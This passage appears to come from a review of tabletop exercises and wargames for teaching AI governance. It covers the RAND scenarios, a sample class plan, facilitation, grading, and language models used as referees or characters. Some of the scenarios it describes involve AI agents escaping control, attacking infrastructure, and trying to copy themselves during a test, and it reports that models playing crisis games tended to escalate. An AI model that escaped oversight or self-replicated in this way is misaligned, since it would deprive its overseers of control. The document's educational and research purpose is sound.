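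The AI version is shorter. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who do not need to prepare. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and foreign relations are otherwise much as they are today. A session runs like this:

1. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, opens a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each player represents a department but can use their own judgement.
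2. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions.
3. The players discuss what the crisis means, compare courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend one to the president.
4. In the second turn, the expert reports a change in the crisis, usually for the worse, and the players advise again.
5. The facilitator asks them to judge their first advice in the light of what they now know.
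6. In some sessions, players also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

The organisers write both turns beforehand, so groups get the same bad news in the second turn whether their advice in the first was excellent or poor. This is useful for research. Millot and colleagues considered having one team play the United States and another play a new nuclear power, but rejected the idea partly because each game might have gone differently, and they could not have compared the players' strategies. However, students never find out whether their advice would have worked.

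### Three European cabinets and FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that the ministers' government had funded and publicly supported.

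The officials used time they could have spent responding to argue about whether they were facing a national crisis or a bad spell of ordinary cybercrime. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had supported a dangerous product, and damaging a company it considered a strategic asset. The officials had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on a risk assessment that the developer provided voluntarily and had reason to make reassuring.

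In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so it is much harder to monitor or restrict. The government no longer had the leverage it held when the only dangerous model belonged to a company it funded.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this changes. Suppose a real crisis would cause 40 points of damage and a false alarm would cause none, while restricting access to FlowGPT would cause 10 points of damage through lost business and embarrassment. In the first turn, the restriction would prevent 30 points of damage in a real crisis, so it is worth imposing if the ministers think a real crisis is more than one-third likely. Once criminals can switch to the rival model, the restriction might prevent only 5 points, so it would do more damage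 than it prevents even if the ministers are certain that the crisis is real.

The officials also discussed measures that do not depend on a single company, such as simulating attacks on critical systems to find their weak points. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

Most of the preparations they called for correspond to something that had held them up:

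| What held the officials up | What they wanted to have ready |
|---|---|
| They could not agree on when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis | Thresholds that the government has agreed in advance |
| They did not know how exposed infrastructure and government systems were | Regular reviews of cyber defences |
| They relied on the developer's account of its own model | Independent technical staff, and rules on what developers must tell the government |
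| International negotiations were too slow | Agreements between several countries that can take effect quickly |
| Broad warnings to the public helped less than specific advice | Practical instructions for the people and organisations most at risk |

The officials thought that public funding and government contracts could give the state leverage to demand information. Public funding had made it embarrassing to act against FlowGPT's developer, but it could also have helped the government get information from the company if the government had attached conditions from the start.

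These are the views of 45 to 60 officials from three allied countries, and the scenario steered them towards some of their conclusions. Players who have just struggled without an independent evaluation of a model will probably ask for one. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, exists partly to carry out such evaluations.

### An attack with no known culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are behind the attacks, spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

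Much of the players' argument was about who had carried out the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces before China could act against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players needed China's help within days to secure networks.

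Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Students can use the same technique in almost any crisis by listing the possible culprits, checking each option against all of them, and starting with those that work in every case.

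Other disagreements were harder to get around. Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for it. A facilitator could ask every group how it would send its instructions.

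The 50 participants in the four runs were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 included nine junior analysts and only one current or former official. It would help teachers to know whether the officials reasoned differently from the junior analysts, but Smith and colleagues report only combined results.

Players finished with a long list of things they wished the government had, including backup systems for infrastructure, ways to counterattack a rogue AI and a private channel to China. The list was long partly because the notetakers were looking for such requests and nobody had to say what they would give up in return. A teacher could give students a budget that covers only three items. RAND plans a better test, in which players may start with some of these capabilities so that researchers can see whether they help. A class would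 also have to update the scenario, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a plan for a channel for AI incidents.

Other RAND scenarios produced different priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. As RAND's Rich Girven explains, China announces a 200-billion-dollar project to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and wants immediate government support. Players needed a credible way to check such technical claims.

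These priorities mostly follow from the scenarios. But players in the FlowGPT, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots exercises all wanted the government to be able to examine an AI system without relying entirely on its developer's word. The need is more convincing because it came up in three exercises rather than one, although RAND helped design all three.

### Crisis exercises on campus

In the Georgia Tech pilot in April 2025, students built the exercise and faculty played it, reversing the usual roles. One student, Divjot Kaur, prepared all the invented documents the players received.

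RAND's players discussed what China might do, but at Georgia Tech someone played China and made its decisions. The lockdowns that surprised the organisers would probably not have come up in a committee discussion of China's likely reaction. Mahajan thought this extreme response revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might behave, but it was one academic's decision in a half-day exercise, and someone with little time to think about a role may simply copy the response to the most recent emergency they remember. The OpenAI player's slogan for the military contracts, "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan", is a good joke but weak evidence about the company.

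Four days after the Georgia Tech pilot, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a session at a symposium of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants first studied its research on the misuse of AI, system failures and cybersecurity. They then received ambiguous intelligence suggesting that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's.

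The symposium drew people from government, industry, think tanks and universities, so the session was not an ordinary class. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such emergencies and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. His view seems to conflict with that of RAND's players, who wanted detailed plans. A government can partly resolve this by preparing the steps that make sense whoever is responsible, because it can do so without knowing which emergency is coming.

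### What a crisis reveals and hides

Players in a crisis exercise first have to decide whether the situation calls for action at all, often using information from a company that may be responsible for the problem. In the payoff tables and Intelligence Rising, players already know that there is a race, and in a treaty simulation they know which clauses they disagree about. Crisis players also learn how little diplomacy can achieve in a week if nobody has prepared for it.

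The British think tank Chatham House argues in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that an AI crisis could produce lasting international rules, but only if governments have prepared beforehand. It recommends having treaty frameworks with agreed red lines ready and giving national AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crises. It accepts that governments might still not use these tools, since that depends on political will at the time.

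A class that has already negotiated a treaty can test this idea by bringing the treaty into a crisis exercise and looking for a clause that helps. The worked example in the previous section would do little against the Robot Insurgency, because its rules cover secret training runs but not AI agents that have already escaped.

The format also leaves out the years before the crisis, when someone might have prevented it. Smith and colleagues defend this by arguing that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that US policy will probably develop in response to particular incidents. That may be true of the United States, but the EU passed its AI Act before any disaster on this scale. Students who play only the crisis could conclude that governing AI mostly means reacting to crises.

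The "Day Before" step is the best remedy. The nuclear exercises centred on the use of nuclear weapons, yet many players concluded that policy should concentrate on preventing such situations. Backcasting also changed what players in the AI exercises noticed. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but concerns about civil rights came up in two sessions with backcasting, when players considered building shutdown switches into a wide range of products. A switch that seems sensible during an attack would also let the government or a hacker turn off people's cars at other times.

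An exercise set in a cabinet committee also leaves out ordinary politics. It has no opposition parties, courts, lobbyists or angry voters, and the ministers do not have to get a law through parliament. The government's support for the developer brings some politics into the FlowGPT scenario, but the ministers still only have to persuade one another.

*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading AI companies are running Pentagon-style war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. A teacher can bring some of this political pressure into a cabinet exercise by adding a journalist who may question any minister, or an opposition leader whose votes the government needs for emergency powers.

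### Students who have never worked in government

RAND's players needed no preparation because Smith and colleagues chose them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and many already knew which department could do what. A student playing the treasury secretary may not know what the Treasury does in a cyberattack. Without help, students are likely to speak in generalities or invent powers that no minister has.

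Georgetown University's law school solves this with experts and time. Georgetown Law's *‘The Sim’ Returns* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in which 18 students play agency heads and other officials, as part of a semester-long course on national security law. The March 2026 edition included a foreign attack on American satellites and drew on technologies such as AI and blockchain. About 30 practitioners and academics wrote the storylines and answered the students' questions as events unfolded, using a 421-page handbook. A professor played the president. Few courses could copy this, because it takes about five experts for every three students.

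Once students know the law, they can struggle with the more interesting problem of disagreement about the facts and the technology. Caroline Moffatt, who played a senior Pentagon official, had expected the policy trade-offs to be the hard part, but found this disagreement harder.

Competitions rely on reading instead. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, runs a contest called Cyber 9/12, in which student teams advise the National Security Council. *From simulation to strategy* (Edwards and Shrestha, 2025) describes an October 2025 round, held with Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, about a fictional Chinese attack on the American power grid. One team knew little about the tensions in the South China Sea at first and learned about them through research. Another based its advice on the US government's real response protocols for cyber emergencies.

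Duke's Sanford Cyber Cup uses the same format with an AI that attacks on its own. Teams received intelligence reports, press coverage and social media posts to study beforehand. A member of the winning undergraduate team told the Sanford School of Public Policy that they had no experience in cybersecurity or policymaking. This suggests that good preparatory materials can get beginners through a briefing. However, the team competed against other undergraduates, so its win does not show that it could advise a real cabinet.

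A shorter class exercise can put the necessary knowledge into two documents. One is a briefing paper for everyone, with the main facts, a list of who attends the meeting, and four or five possible responses, including who has to approve each one and how long it takes. Officials in RAND's exercises also receive prepared courses of action, so this is not a simplification for beginners. The paper should still leave room for students to add an option of their own.

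The second document is a role card. An illustrative one for a class version of the FlowGPT scenario might read:

> You are the economy minister. Your ministry invested 300 million euros in FlowGPT's developer, and you defended the investment in parliament last month. You can stop further payments today, but only the interior minister can ask a court to make the company switch the model off, and that takes three days. The company's chief executive has told you privately that criminals are using "a few hundred accounts". You have no way to check this, and you have not told your colleagues.

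The card gives the student a power, a limit, a motive and a piece of information. If the interior minister's card contains a police estimate of 20,000 accounts, the ministers will discover the problem with relying on a company's version of events when they compare notes. The legal powers on this card are invented, and the teacher should tell students so or replace them with the real law of the country they are playing.

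Students can learn some useful skills without knowing about government. Fred Bailey, a judge at the Cyber 9/12 round, noticed that two of the top three teams clearly separated what they knew, what was unconfirmed and what they did not know. A teacher can require a one-page memo under those three headings, which makes it harder for students to hide a guess in a confident recommendation.

Students also lack an official's sense of what is normal. They cannot sensibly debate whether 65 serious cyberattacks in a month are a national crisis unless they know from the briefing paper whether an ordinary month has 10 or 60.

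## What does a teacher need to run one of these in a course?

A teacher usually knows the class size, the hours available and who can help before choosing an exercise, and these rule out many options. A class of 40, for example, would need four games of Intelligence Rising at once, and so four people who know the subject well enough to run a game for a whole afternoon.

| What students should learn | Format | Players per table | Time in class | Staff |
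|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why rivals race when neither wants to | Payoff table, played over several rounds | 2 | 30 to 45 minutes | One teacher |
| How a treaty's wording affects whether states keep it | Negotiation simulation | 10 to 15 | Two sessions of 90 minutes | One person per two tables |
| How secrecy and domestic politics affect a race | Scenario game | 8 to 14 | 3 to 5 hours | One knowledgeable facilitator per table |
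| How to act before the facts are clear | Tabletop exercise | 10 to 16 | 1 to 2 hours, plus debrief | One person per two tables |
| How to give advice and defend it | Briefing contest | Teams of 3 or 4 | About 25 minutes per team | A panel of judges |

The staffing figures are rough. For disaster exercises, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Planning a Pediatric Tabletop Exercise* (2025) recommends about one facilitator for every 15 to 20 players. A scenario game needs more staff because somebody has to rule on the players' moves. A briefing contest with ten teams and a single panel would take more than four hours.

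### A plan for 40 students and two 90-minute sessions

With 40 students, the teacher can run one game with large delegations or several small tables. One game is easier to staff and gives everybody the same events to discuss afterwards. But if one person speaks at a time, each of the 40 students gets less than a minute in 35 minutes of bargaining, compared with three and a half minutes at a table of ten. Large delegations work better when students are studying arguments inside a government, because most of the talking then happens within the delegation.

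*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly undergraduates. It found that teams of three usually worked best and that some members of larger teams stopped contributing.

The example plan below has four tables of ten students, and the teacher and an assistant each look after two tables. Every table has five roles: the US government, the Chinese government, the EU, an American AI company, and a small country where the company rents a data centre. Two students share each role. Allison Stanger of Middlebury College describes this arrangement in *Teaching With Model Diplomacy* (2017), a discussion hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In each pair, one student speaks while the other looks things up on a laptop and passes notes, and they swap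 halfway through.

In the scenario, copies of the company's newest AI agent are running in the rented data centre, and nobody there started them. Somebody may have stolen the agent, or it may have escaped. Each pair receives one private fact:

- The company's monitoring system flagged odd behaviour by the agent two weeks ago, and managers decided to wait.
- US intelligence has seen a Chinese hacking group probing the data centre.
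- Chinese officials have found the agent on one of their own university networks and have told nobody.
- The host country can cut the power, but a hospital system runs on the same computers.
- The EU has a complaint from a company employee that the agent tried to copy itself during a test.

Together, these facts point to an escape. The American fact alone points to China.

Students read a two-page briefing and their role card before the first session and write a one-page memo on what their role wants. The first session then runs like this:

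1. The teacher explains the rules and timetable (10 minutes).
2. Pairs plan (10 minutes).
3. Pairs bargain with anyone at their table (20 minutes).
4. Each pair announces one action, and the table settles the results (10 minutes).
5. Each table opens a sealed envelope with an inject, a news report that the agent has appeared in a second country (5 minutes).
6. Students swap places within their pairs, and the table bargains again (15 minutes).
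7. Pairs announce their second actions, and the table settles them (10 minutes).
8. Each student writes down, in silence, what their pair decided, why, and what they think the other pairs were hiding (10 minutes).

The second session is entirely debrief, because Vykopal and colleagues found that students consistently wanted more time for debriefing than the schedule allowed. The written notes matter because the debrief may be a week after the exercise, and students who know the outcome will misremember what they expected.

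A teacher with only one class period can run a useful exercise. Brandon Archuleta, who taught at the US Military Academy, told the CFR discussion that he fitted a simulated National Security Council meeting into 55 minutes by giving cadets the materials a few days earlier. He included the role of president when he wanted a decision and left it out when he wanted recommendations.

### What the facilitator has to know

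Free-form play depends on the facilitator's knowledge because players can ask anything, and the answer can decide the game. A wrong answer also teaches the mistake to every player. The US Army War College had this problem when it let students write open-ended plans for a war over Taiwan. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, published in the college's online journal, War Room, reports that questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours came up continually. In an AI game, a student might ask how long a thief would need to start using a stolen model, or whether inspectors can tell from outside what a data centre is doing.

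The college recommends preparing a guide to each side's capabilities that everyone can consult. For an AI exercise, a single page could list how long it takes to train a model, who can order a data centre to close, and how long each legal step takes. Students can challenge a written guide more easily than an improvised ruling.

The rules of a game can also reduce the number of rulings the facilitator has to make. *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) does this in a negotiation game about the war in Ukraine by separating a government's choice from its effects. No argument or dice roll can force another player's government to agree, and when every necessary party agrees, the agreement normally stands. The facilitator rules only when the effect is uncertain, such as whether a monitoring mission will work.

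Taylor then has the players estimate the odds themselves. In the class plan, the pairs would all hold up cards with their percentages at the same time. If the cards show 20, 40, 60, 60 and 80, the middle value is 60, and the action succeeds on a roll of 60 or less out of 100. One pair's exaggerated estimate cannot move the middle value far, but three pairs with the same interest can. Beginners will also misjudge some odds, so the method reduces what the facilitator has to know but doesn't make the results more accurate.

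The teacher also has to watch the students. Anthony Wayne, a former US ambassador, told the CFR discussion that he stopped his first simulation after an hour because students were giving their own opinions. He asked whether the secretary of defense would really argue that, and the students then played their roles. Vykopal and colleagues warn that even when software delivers the injects on time, the facilitator can fail to notice that a quiet team is stuck.

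The 16 experts in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues) agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief were critical, and that realism was not essential. They disagreed about how actively a facilitator should intervene. These are opinions rather than test results, but they suggest that a spare hour is better spent on the debrief questions than on a convincing fake news bulletin.

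### Ready-made kits

A kit saves the teacher from inventing roles, conflicts and documents. *No Man's Land*, from the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, has eight characters: five chief executives of AI companies, a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. In the scenario, a comedian has won the US presidency by promising to replace every federal worker with AI, and the players have to weigh safety against speed, and commercial secrecy against open-source software. A teacher can request the kit from the firm. A class of 40 would need five copies, with one student per character.

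The kit is less suitable for a course on international governance because every character is American. A teacher could replace a company role with a Chinese official, but would then have to check whether the remaining roles still had reasons to bargain with one another.

The Council on Foreign Relations' Model Diplomacy provides free materials for simulated National Security Council meetings. Vykopal and colleagues offer an open-source platform for computer-based exercises, with a library of scenarios. They found that building a first exercise takes longer than designers expect, but repeating it with a new class takes little extra work.

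Taylor wrote the Ukraine game with GPT in a few hours. It has six roles, twelve issue cards and eight turns, and takes either a full day or two sessions to play. Taylor is a retired defence analyst with long professional gaming experience, so a teacher designing a first game will probably need longer. Vykopal and colleagues found AI tools useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice and for spotting gaps in a scenario, but not for deciding what the exercise should teach or how hard it should be.

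### The debrief

Students who have just been competing may not be ready to hear criticism. Kuehn (2021), in *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, a study of an American school for mid-career officers, reports that this shift is hard and that the amount of material can overwhelm everyone. It helps to begin with facts and judge anyone's performance later.

The 90 minutes might run like this:

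1. **Reveal (10 minutes).** Each pair reads out its private fact. Students compare what they hear with what they wrote at the end of the first session.
2. **Reconstruct (20 minutes).** Each table draws a timeline that shows what every pair knew when it acted.
3. **Compare tables (15 minutes).** The class looks for decisions that differed between tables.
4. **Separate causes (20 minutes).** Students mark each turning point as the result of a rule, a dice roll or a choice.
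5. **Compare with real events (15 minutes).**
6. **Start the written reflection (10 minutes).**

The timeline keeps students from judging a decision by its result. If the American pair threatened China in the first turn, the class should ask whether that was reasonable given the intelligence report before discussing how badly it turned out.

Running the game at parallel tables makes it easier to tell whether a decision came from the role card or from the players. If the Chinese pair hid its discovery at all four tables, the role card probably encouraged secrecy, but if only one pair hid it, that pair's own judgement is a better explanation. Four tables are still a small sample. If each pair were equally likely to hide or share the discovery, all four would make the same choice one time in eight.

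Students can test a ruling by keeping the dice roll and changing the odds. Suppose one table gave a shutdown of the data centre a 60% chance, rolled 52 and succeeded. The same roll would have failed at a table that set the chance at 40%. The class can then discuss which estimate was better and why, which is more useful than arguing about whether the dice were unfair.

The following questions suit most of the exercises:

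- Which of your beliefs about another team was wrong, and what made you believe it?
- What did you hold back, and what would you have risked by sharing it?
- What else did you consider doing, and why did you reject it?
- If the roll had gone the other way, what would you have done next?
- Which sensible action did the rules make impossible, or too easy?
- What would a real official have known that you did not?
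- Which real event does this most resemble, and where does the resemblance end?

The obvious comparison for this scenario is the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes an exercise about that incident in which the players, who include investigators and sceptics, have to deal with what anyone could prove afterwards about the agents' intentions. Students can ask what evidence would have convinced their own table that the agent had escaped. They can also discuss whether the incident channel that the United States and China planned in September 2026 would have persuaded the Chinese pair to speak up.

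### Grading

Grading students on whether they win changes how they play. Staff in Kuehn's study saw some students look for loopholes that would earn points instead of thinking about the problem, while others blamed their losses on flaws in the game. The staff also thought that winning could make students believe there was one right answer.

A grade for winning is partly a grade for luck. If two teams make the same plan with a 60% chance of success, they will get different results 48% of the time.

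The US military is having a similar argument about its proposal to use wargames to evaluate senior officers. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) quotes Thomas Nagle, who argues that such a test must measure what matters, give the same grade for the same performance and mean the same thing across the services. There is little published evidence that wargames can do this. A classroom exercise has lower stakes, but students still face different tests depending on whether their table cooperates or collapses.

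It is fairer to grade work that every student can do well whatever happened at their table, as Janzwood does in the McGill climate course. A simple scheme for the 40-student plan could be:

| Work and share of the mark | Weak work | Strong work |
|---|---|---|
| Memo before play, individual (30%) | Describes the role's country in general terms | Uses an official statement or law to infer what the role would refuse |
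| Decision log, shared by the pair (20%) | Lists what happened | Records what the pair knew and expected when it acted |
| Reflection after the debrief, individual (50%) | Retells the game or praises it | Traces one turning point to a rule, a roll or a choice, and tests the explanation against a real event |

The individual papers address another problem in Kuehn's study, that team dynamics can hide what each member understood. Play should still count indirectly, because a pair that makes no real decisions will have nothing to put in its log. Teachers should also require every reflection to name one thing the exercise got wrong. Otherwise, students may write that it taught them what the teacher intended.

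Teachers cannot easily observe individual students during play. Kuehn found that staff had to run the game, guide the teams and assess students at the same time, and about a third of the teachers were in their first year.

### Language models as game staff

Teachers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for some of this work. A model can help decide results, play a character or advise a student, and the evidence differs for each use.

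The Army War College used AI models to help adjudicate a few seminars during the 2026 academic year. Over three days, students wrote plans for a war over Taiwan. Faculty discussed the main results, then gave a model the plans, the scenario book and each team's private instructions. The model looked for points where the plans collided, recommended an outcome, and drafted a timeline and an intelligence report. In large battles, the faculty decided who won and the model estimated the losses.

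The participating faculty judged the game a success, mainly because students could concentrate on their plans instead of complicated rules. The model sometimes invented facts, which instructors had to correct. The government-provided software kept freezing and losing information, so the seminars moved to commercial tools, often on instructors' own paid subscriptions. The detailed report took 30 to 60 minutes to reach the students, too long for a 90-minute class, though one instructor announced the main results immediately.

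How much freedom the model has affects how consistent it is. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise, kept every dice roll fixed and had models rule on them. Then the same models ruled again:

| How the model ruled | Claude Opus 5: results that changed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: results that changed |
|---|---|---|
| It could adjust a difficulty set by the rules | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| It set the difficulty itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

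The 40-student plan produces 40 actions. If asked twice, a model working without a written rule might decide five or six of them differently, compared with one or two when it starts from a written rule. The overall success rate probably wouldn't reveal this inconsistency. When a panel of four models changed 40 results compared with the rulebook, the number of successful actions rose by only eight. Epstein measured how much the rulings varied but didn't measure whether they were right.

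An AI system narrates the results in Contrary Research's game, so Epstein's findings give a reason to doubt what Contrary Research tells players, which is that there are no dice or luck and that results depend on their strategy. A teacher who uses an AI model as referee should give it written odds to start from, ask it to explain each ruling and keep the right to overrule it.

If a class has too few students to fill every role, an AI model can play the remaining characters. Lama Mourad built Carleton's Protocol 97 because students in the older version of the negotiation arrived with fixed talking points and learned little new during play. Many students in the pilot said the version with Claude felt more like a real negotiation, but they had no real negotiation to compare it with, and Mourad reports no test beyond their impressions.

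Characters played by AI models may not behave like people, however. Pääbo's *How to enhance IR simulations with an AI tool?* describes a simulation at the University of Tartu in Estonia, in which 20 students in 2023 and 14 in 2024 managed a fictional Baltic security crisis on online forums. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot supplied much of the content. According to the university's *Key take-aways*, the models avoided conflict and steered even intense confrontations towards compromise, so the teacher had to edit their messages. The models also resisted writing invented news until the teacher stated at the start that everything was fictional. Pasting in real press releases as examples made the text more convincing.

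Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In a test described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions, and all the models were prone to sudden escalation. The setting may explain part of the difference, because choosing from a list that includes attacks is unlike drafting a government's press statement. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two AI-played nuclear powers and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

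Both groups of experiments used particular models in particular settings, and newer models may behave differently. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares model and human decisions in crisis simulations designed for training people, and notes that such comparisons are still scarce. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that copied human decision-making would capture how strange people can be. For example, a model that defaults to compromise might never have ordered the lockdown that surprised the organisers at Georgia Tech.

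An AI model that agrees too easily causes the most trouble in the roles that drive the conflict. If it plays China and quickly agrees to inspections, students may conclude that verification is easy to negotiate. A teacher can test the model in its role two or three times beforehand with different offers, and give it only minor roles if it accepts everything.

Colegio Nueva Granada, a secondary school in Bogotá, uses ChatGPT as both opponent and tutor. Students in grades 10 to 12 paste a file of instructions and one of six crisis scenarios into ChatGPT, make 20 decisions and then receive feedback against a six-point rubric (Knox and Hessee, *AI War Games*, 2026). If a student deliberately keeps making the crisis worse, the simulation stops and moves to feedback.

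This stopping rule keeps teenagers from treating a war as entertainment, but it also prevents them from seeing where escalation leads. The feedback does not count towards a grade, which is sensible because a model's judgements can vary a lot. Knox and Hessee are enthusiastic but report no comparison with students who did something else.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project sought a developer for an online version of its exercise in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, with the eventual goal of reaching millions of people. It suggested that language models could play the other characters, so nobody would need to facilitate. The team expected the online version to feel very different from the exercise in person. One reader urged the team to allow any mix of people and models from the start.

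Vykopal and colleagues found that exercises students start by themselves reach the most people but leave out the discussion where most of the learning happens. A class could get some of the reach and some of the discussion by having students play alone as homework, then bring their saved transcripts to a debrief and compare what the model allowed each of them to do.

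## Do students learn more from simulations than from other teaching?

Nobody yet knows whether students learn more from games about international AI governance than from other teaching. There seem to be no published studies that test players before and after such a game or compare one with a lecture or case discussion, although a small study could easily go unnoticed. The closest evidence comes from simulated climate negotiations and games about how AI systems work. Players often know or care a little more afterwards, but few researchers checked whether another kind of class would have worked as well.

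### What "learning more" can mean

Students can enjoy a game without learning anything from it, and they can learn a fact and forget it within months. Evaluators therefore have to state whether they measured enjoyment, immediate learning or retention. Results on any of these can also look good for reasons that have little to do with the game.

| Outcome | A way to measure it | Another possible reason for a good score |
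|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Ask students whether they would play again | They were glad to miss a lecture |
| Self-reported learning | Ask students how much they learned | They were busy and felt productive |
| Tested knowledge | Mark answers to factual questions | They saw the same questions before the game |
| Skills | Have students analyse or negotiate an unfamiliar case | They were already good at it |
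| Attitudes | Ask about worries and policy views before and after | They guessed what the teacher hoped to hear |
| Retention | Repeat the test months later | The course returned to the topic |

Many evaluations stop at the first two rows. *Gamifying Cyber Governance* (2026) describes a virtual escape room for teaching cybersecurity policy. Its developers surveyed students about their engagement and concluded that the format worked, which was reasonable because they were asking how to make the subject more engaging. But students also drafted a policy during the game, and marking drafts written before and after it would have shown whether they had improved.

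A project closer to AI governance has the same gap. Between January and March 2026, researchers in the UK and Australia ran a "megagame", a role-play for a large group, about misinformation, fairness and how far to trust recommendations from AI. According to RAi UK's *Gaming Ethics Across Borders*, the students, researchers and practitioners who played consistently reported that the game helped them think more critically. The learning results published so far are self-reported, and people are poor judges of whether their own thinking has become more critical. The team collected comparable data in both countries, so it may be able to say more later.

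### What is known about Intelligence Rising

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe the game can change players' beliefs a lot, which they say was not obvious to them when they started. They report that playing made it normal to talk about AI transforming society, a subject that can seem too speculative in a professional setting. They also report that players became humbler about planning after other teams thwarted their plans, and better understood why governments and companies act as they do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games.

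The facilitators' impressions are hard to interpret. For example, they observed that players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turn or two, and about catastrophe later. The players' beliefs may have changed, or they may just have been responding to the game, in which the AI becomes far more powerful with every turn. To tell the difference, the facilitators would need to ask the same players what they think about real-world AI before the game and again some weeks later.

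The facilitators also say that players arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. This impression would be easy to test. Before and after the game, each player could write down the earliest and latest year in which they expect, say, AI to do most office work. If the gap grew, and stayed wider than in a group that had only read about the topic, that would be good evidence for the facilitators' claim.

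CSER says that the game's organisers survey participants before and after games, observe play and collect the facilitator's assessment, and that publications based on this material will follow shortly. In 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay listed two papers in preparation. One, on the facilitators' reflections, came out in 2025. The other was to examine how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention separate research using surveys and interviews. As of December 2026, no such study of the players seems to have appeared.

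A teacher choosing the game today has little evidence of its effects beyond the designers' own claims. The delay in publishing doesn't show that the game fails to teach. Small charities are often slow to publish, and this one estimates that it reached only about 150 players in its first 18 months.

### Games about how AI works

Some researchers have tested what players know about AI systems, as opposed to AI policy. In *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), players spent six seven-minute rounds exploring how image generators behave. Before and after playing, they answered seven open-ended questions, such as how these systems represent social and cultural elements. The researchers scored each answer 1 if it was accurate, 0 if it showed no clear understanding and −1 if it was flawed.

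A governance course could copy this scale because it separates ignorance from error. A student who has never thought about treaty inspections and one who is sure that satellites can see what a data centre is computing would both get 0 on an ordinary test, though the second is further from the right answer. If a game moved students from ignorance to error, or from 0 to −1 on this scale, the harm would not show up in right-or-wrong marking.

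Choosing the questions is harder. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) describes two approaches used in a summer workshop for 16 girls aged 13 to 18. For one game, the girls judged AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses beforehand, and pictures of executives and executive assistants afterwards. Before and after the other game, they said how far they agreed that bias in AI is harmless and explained why.

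If the second set of pictures shows the bias more clearly than the first, scores will rise even if nobody has learned anything. If the question stays the same, scores may rise because students have had longer to think about it. The usual remedy is to write two versions of the test and give half the students version A first and the other half version B first, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out.

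### The best-documented role-play

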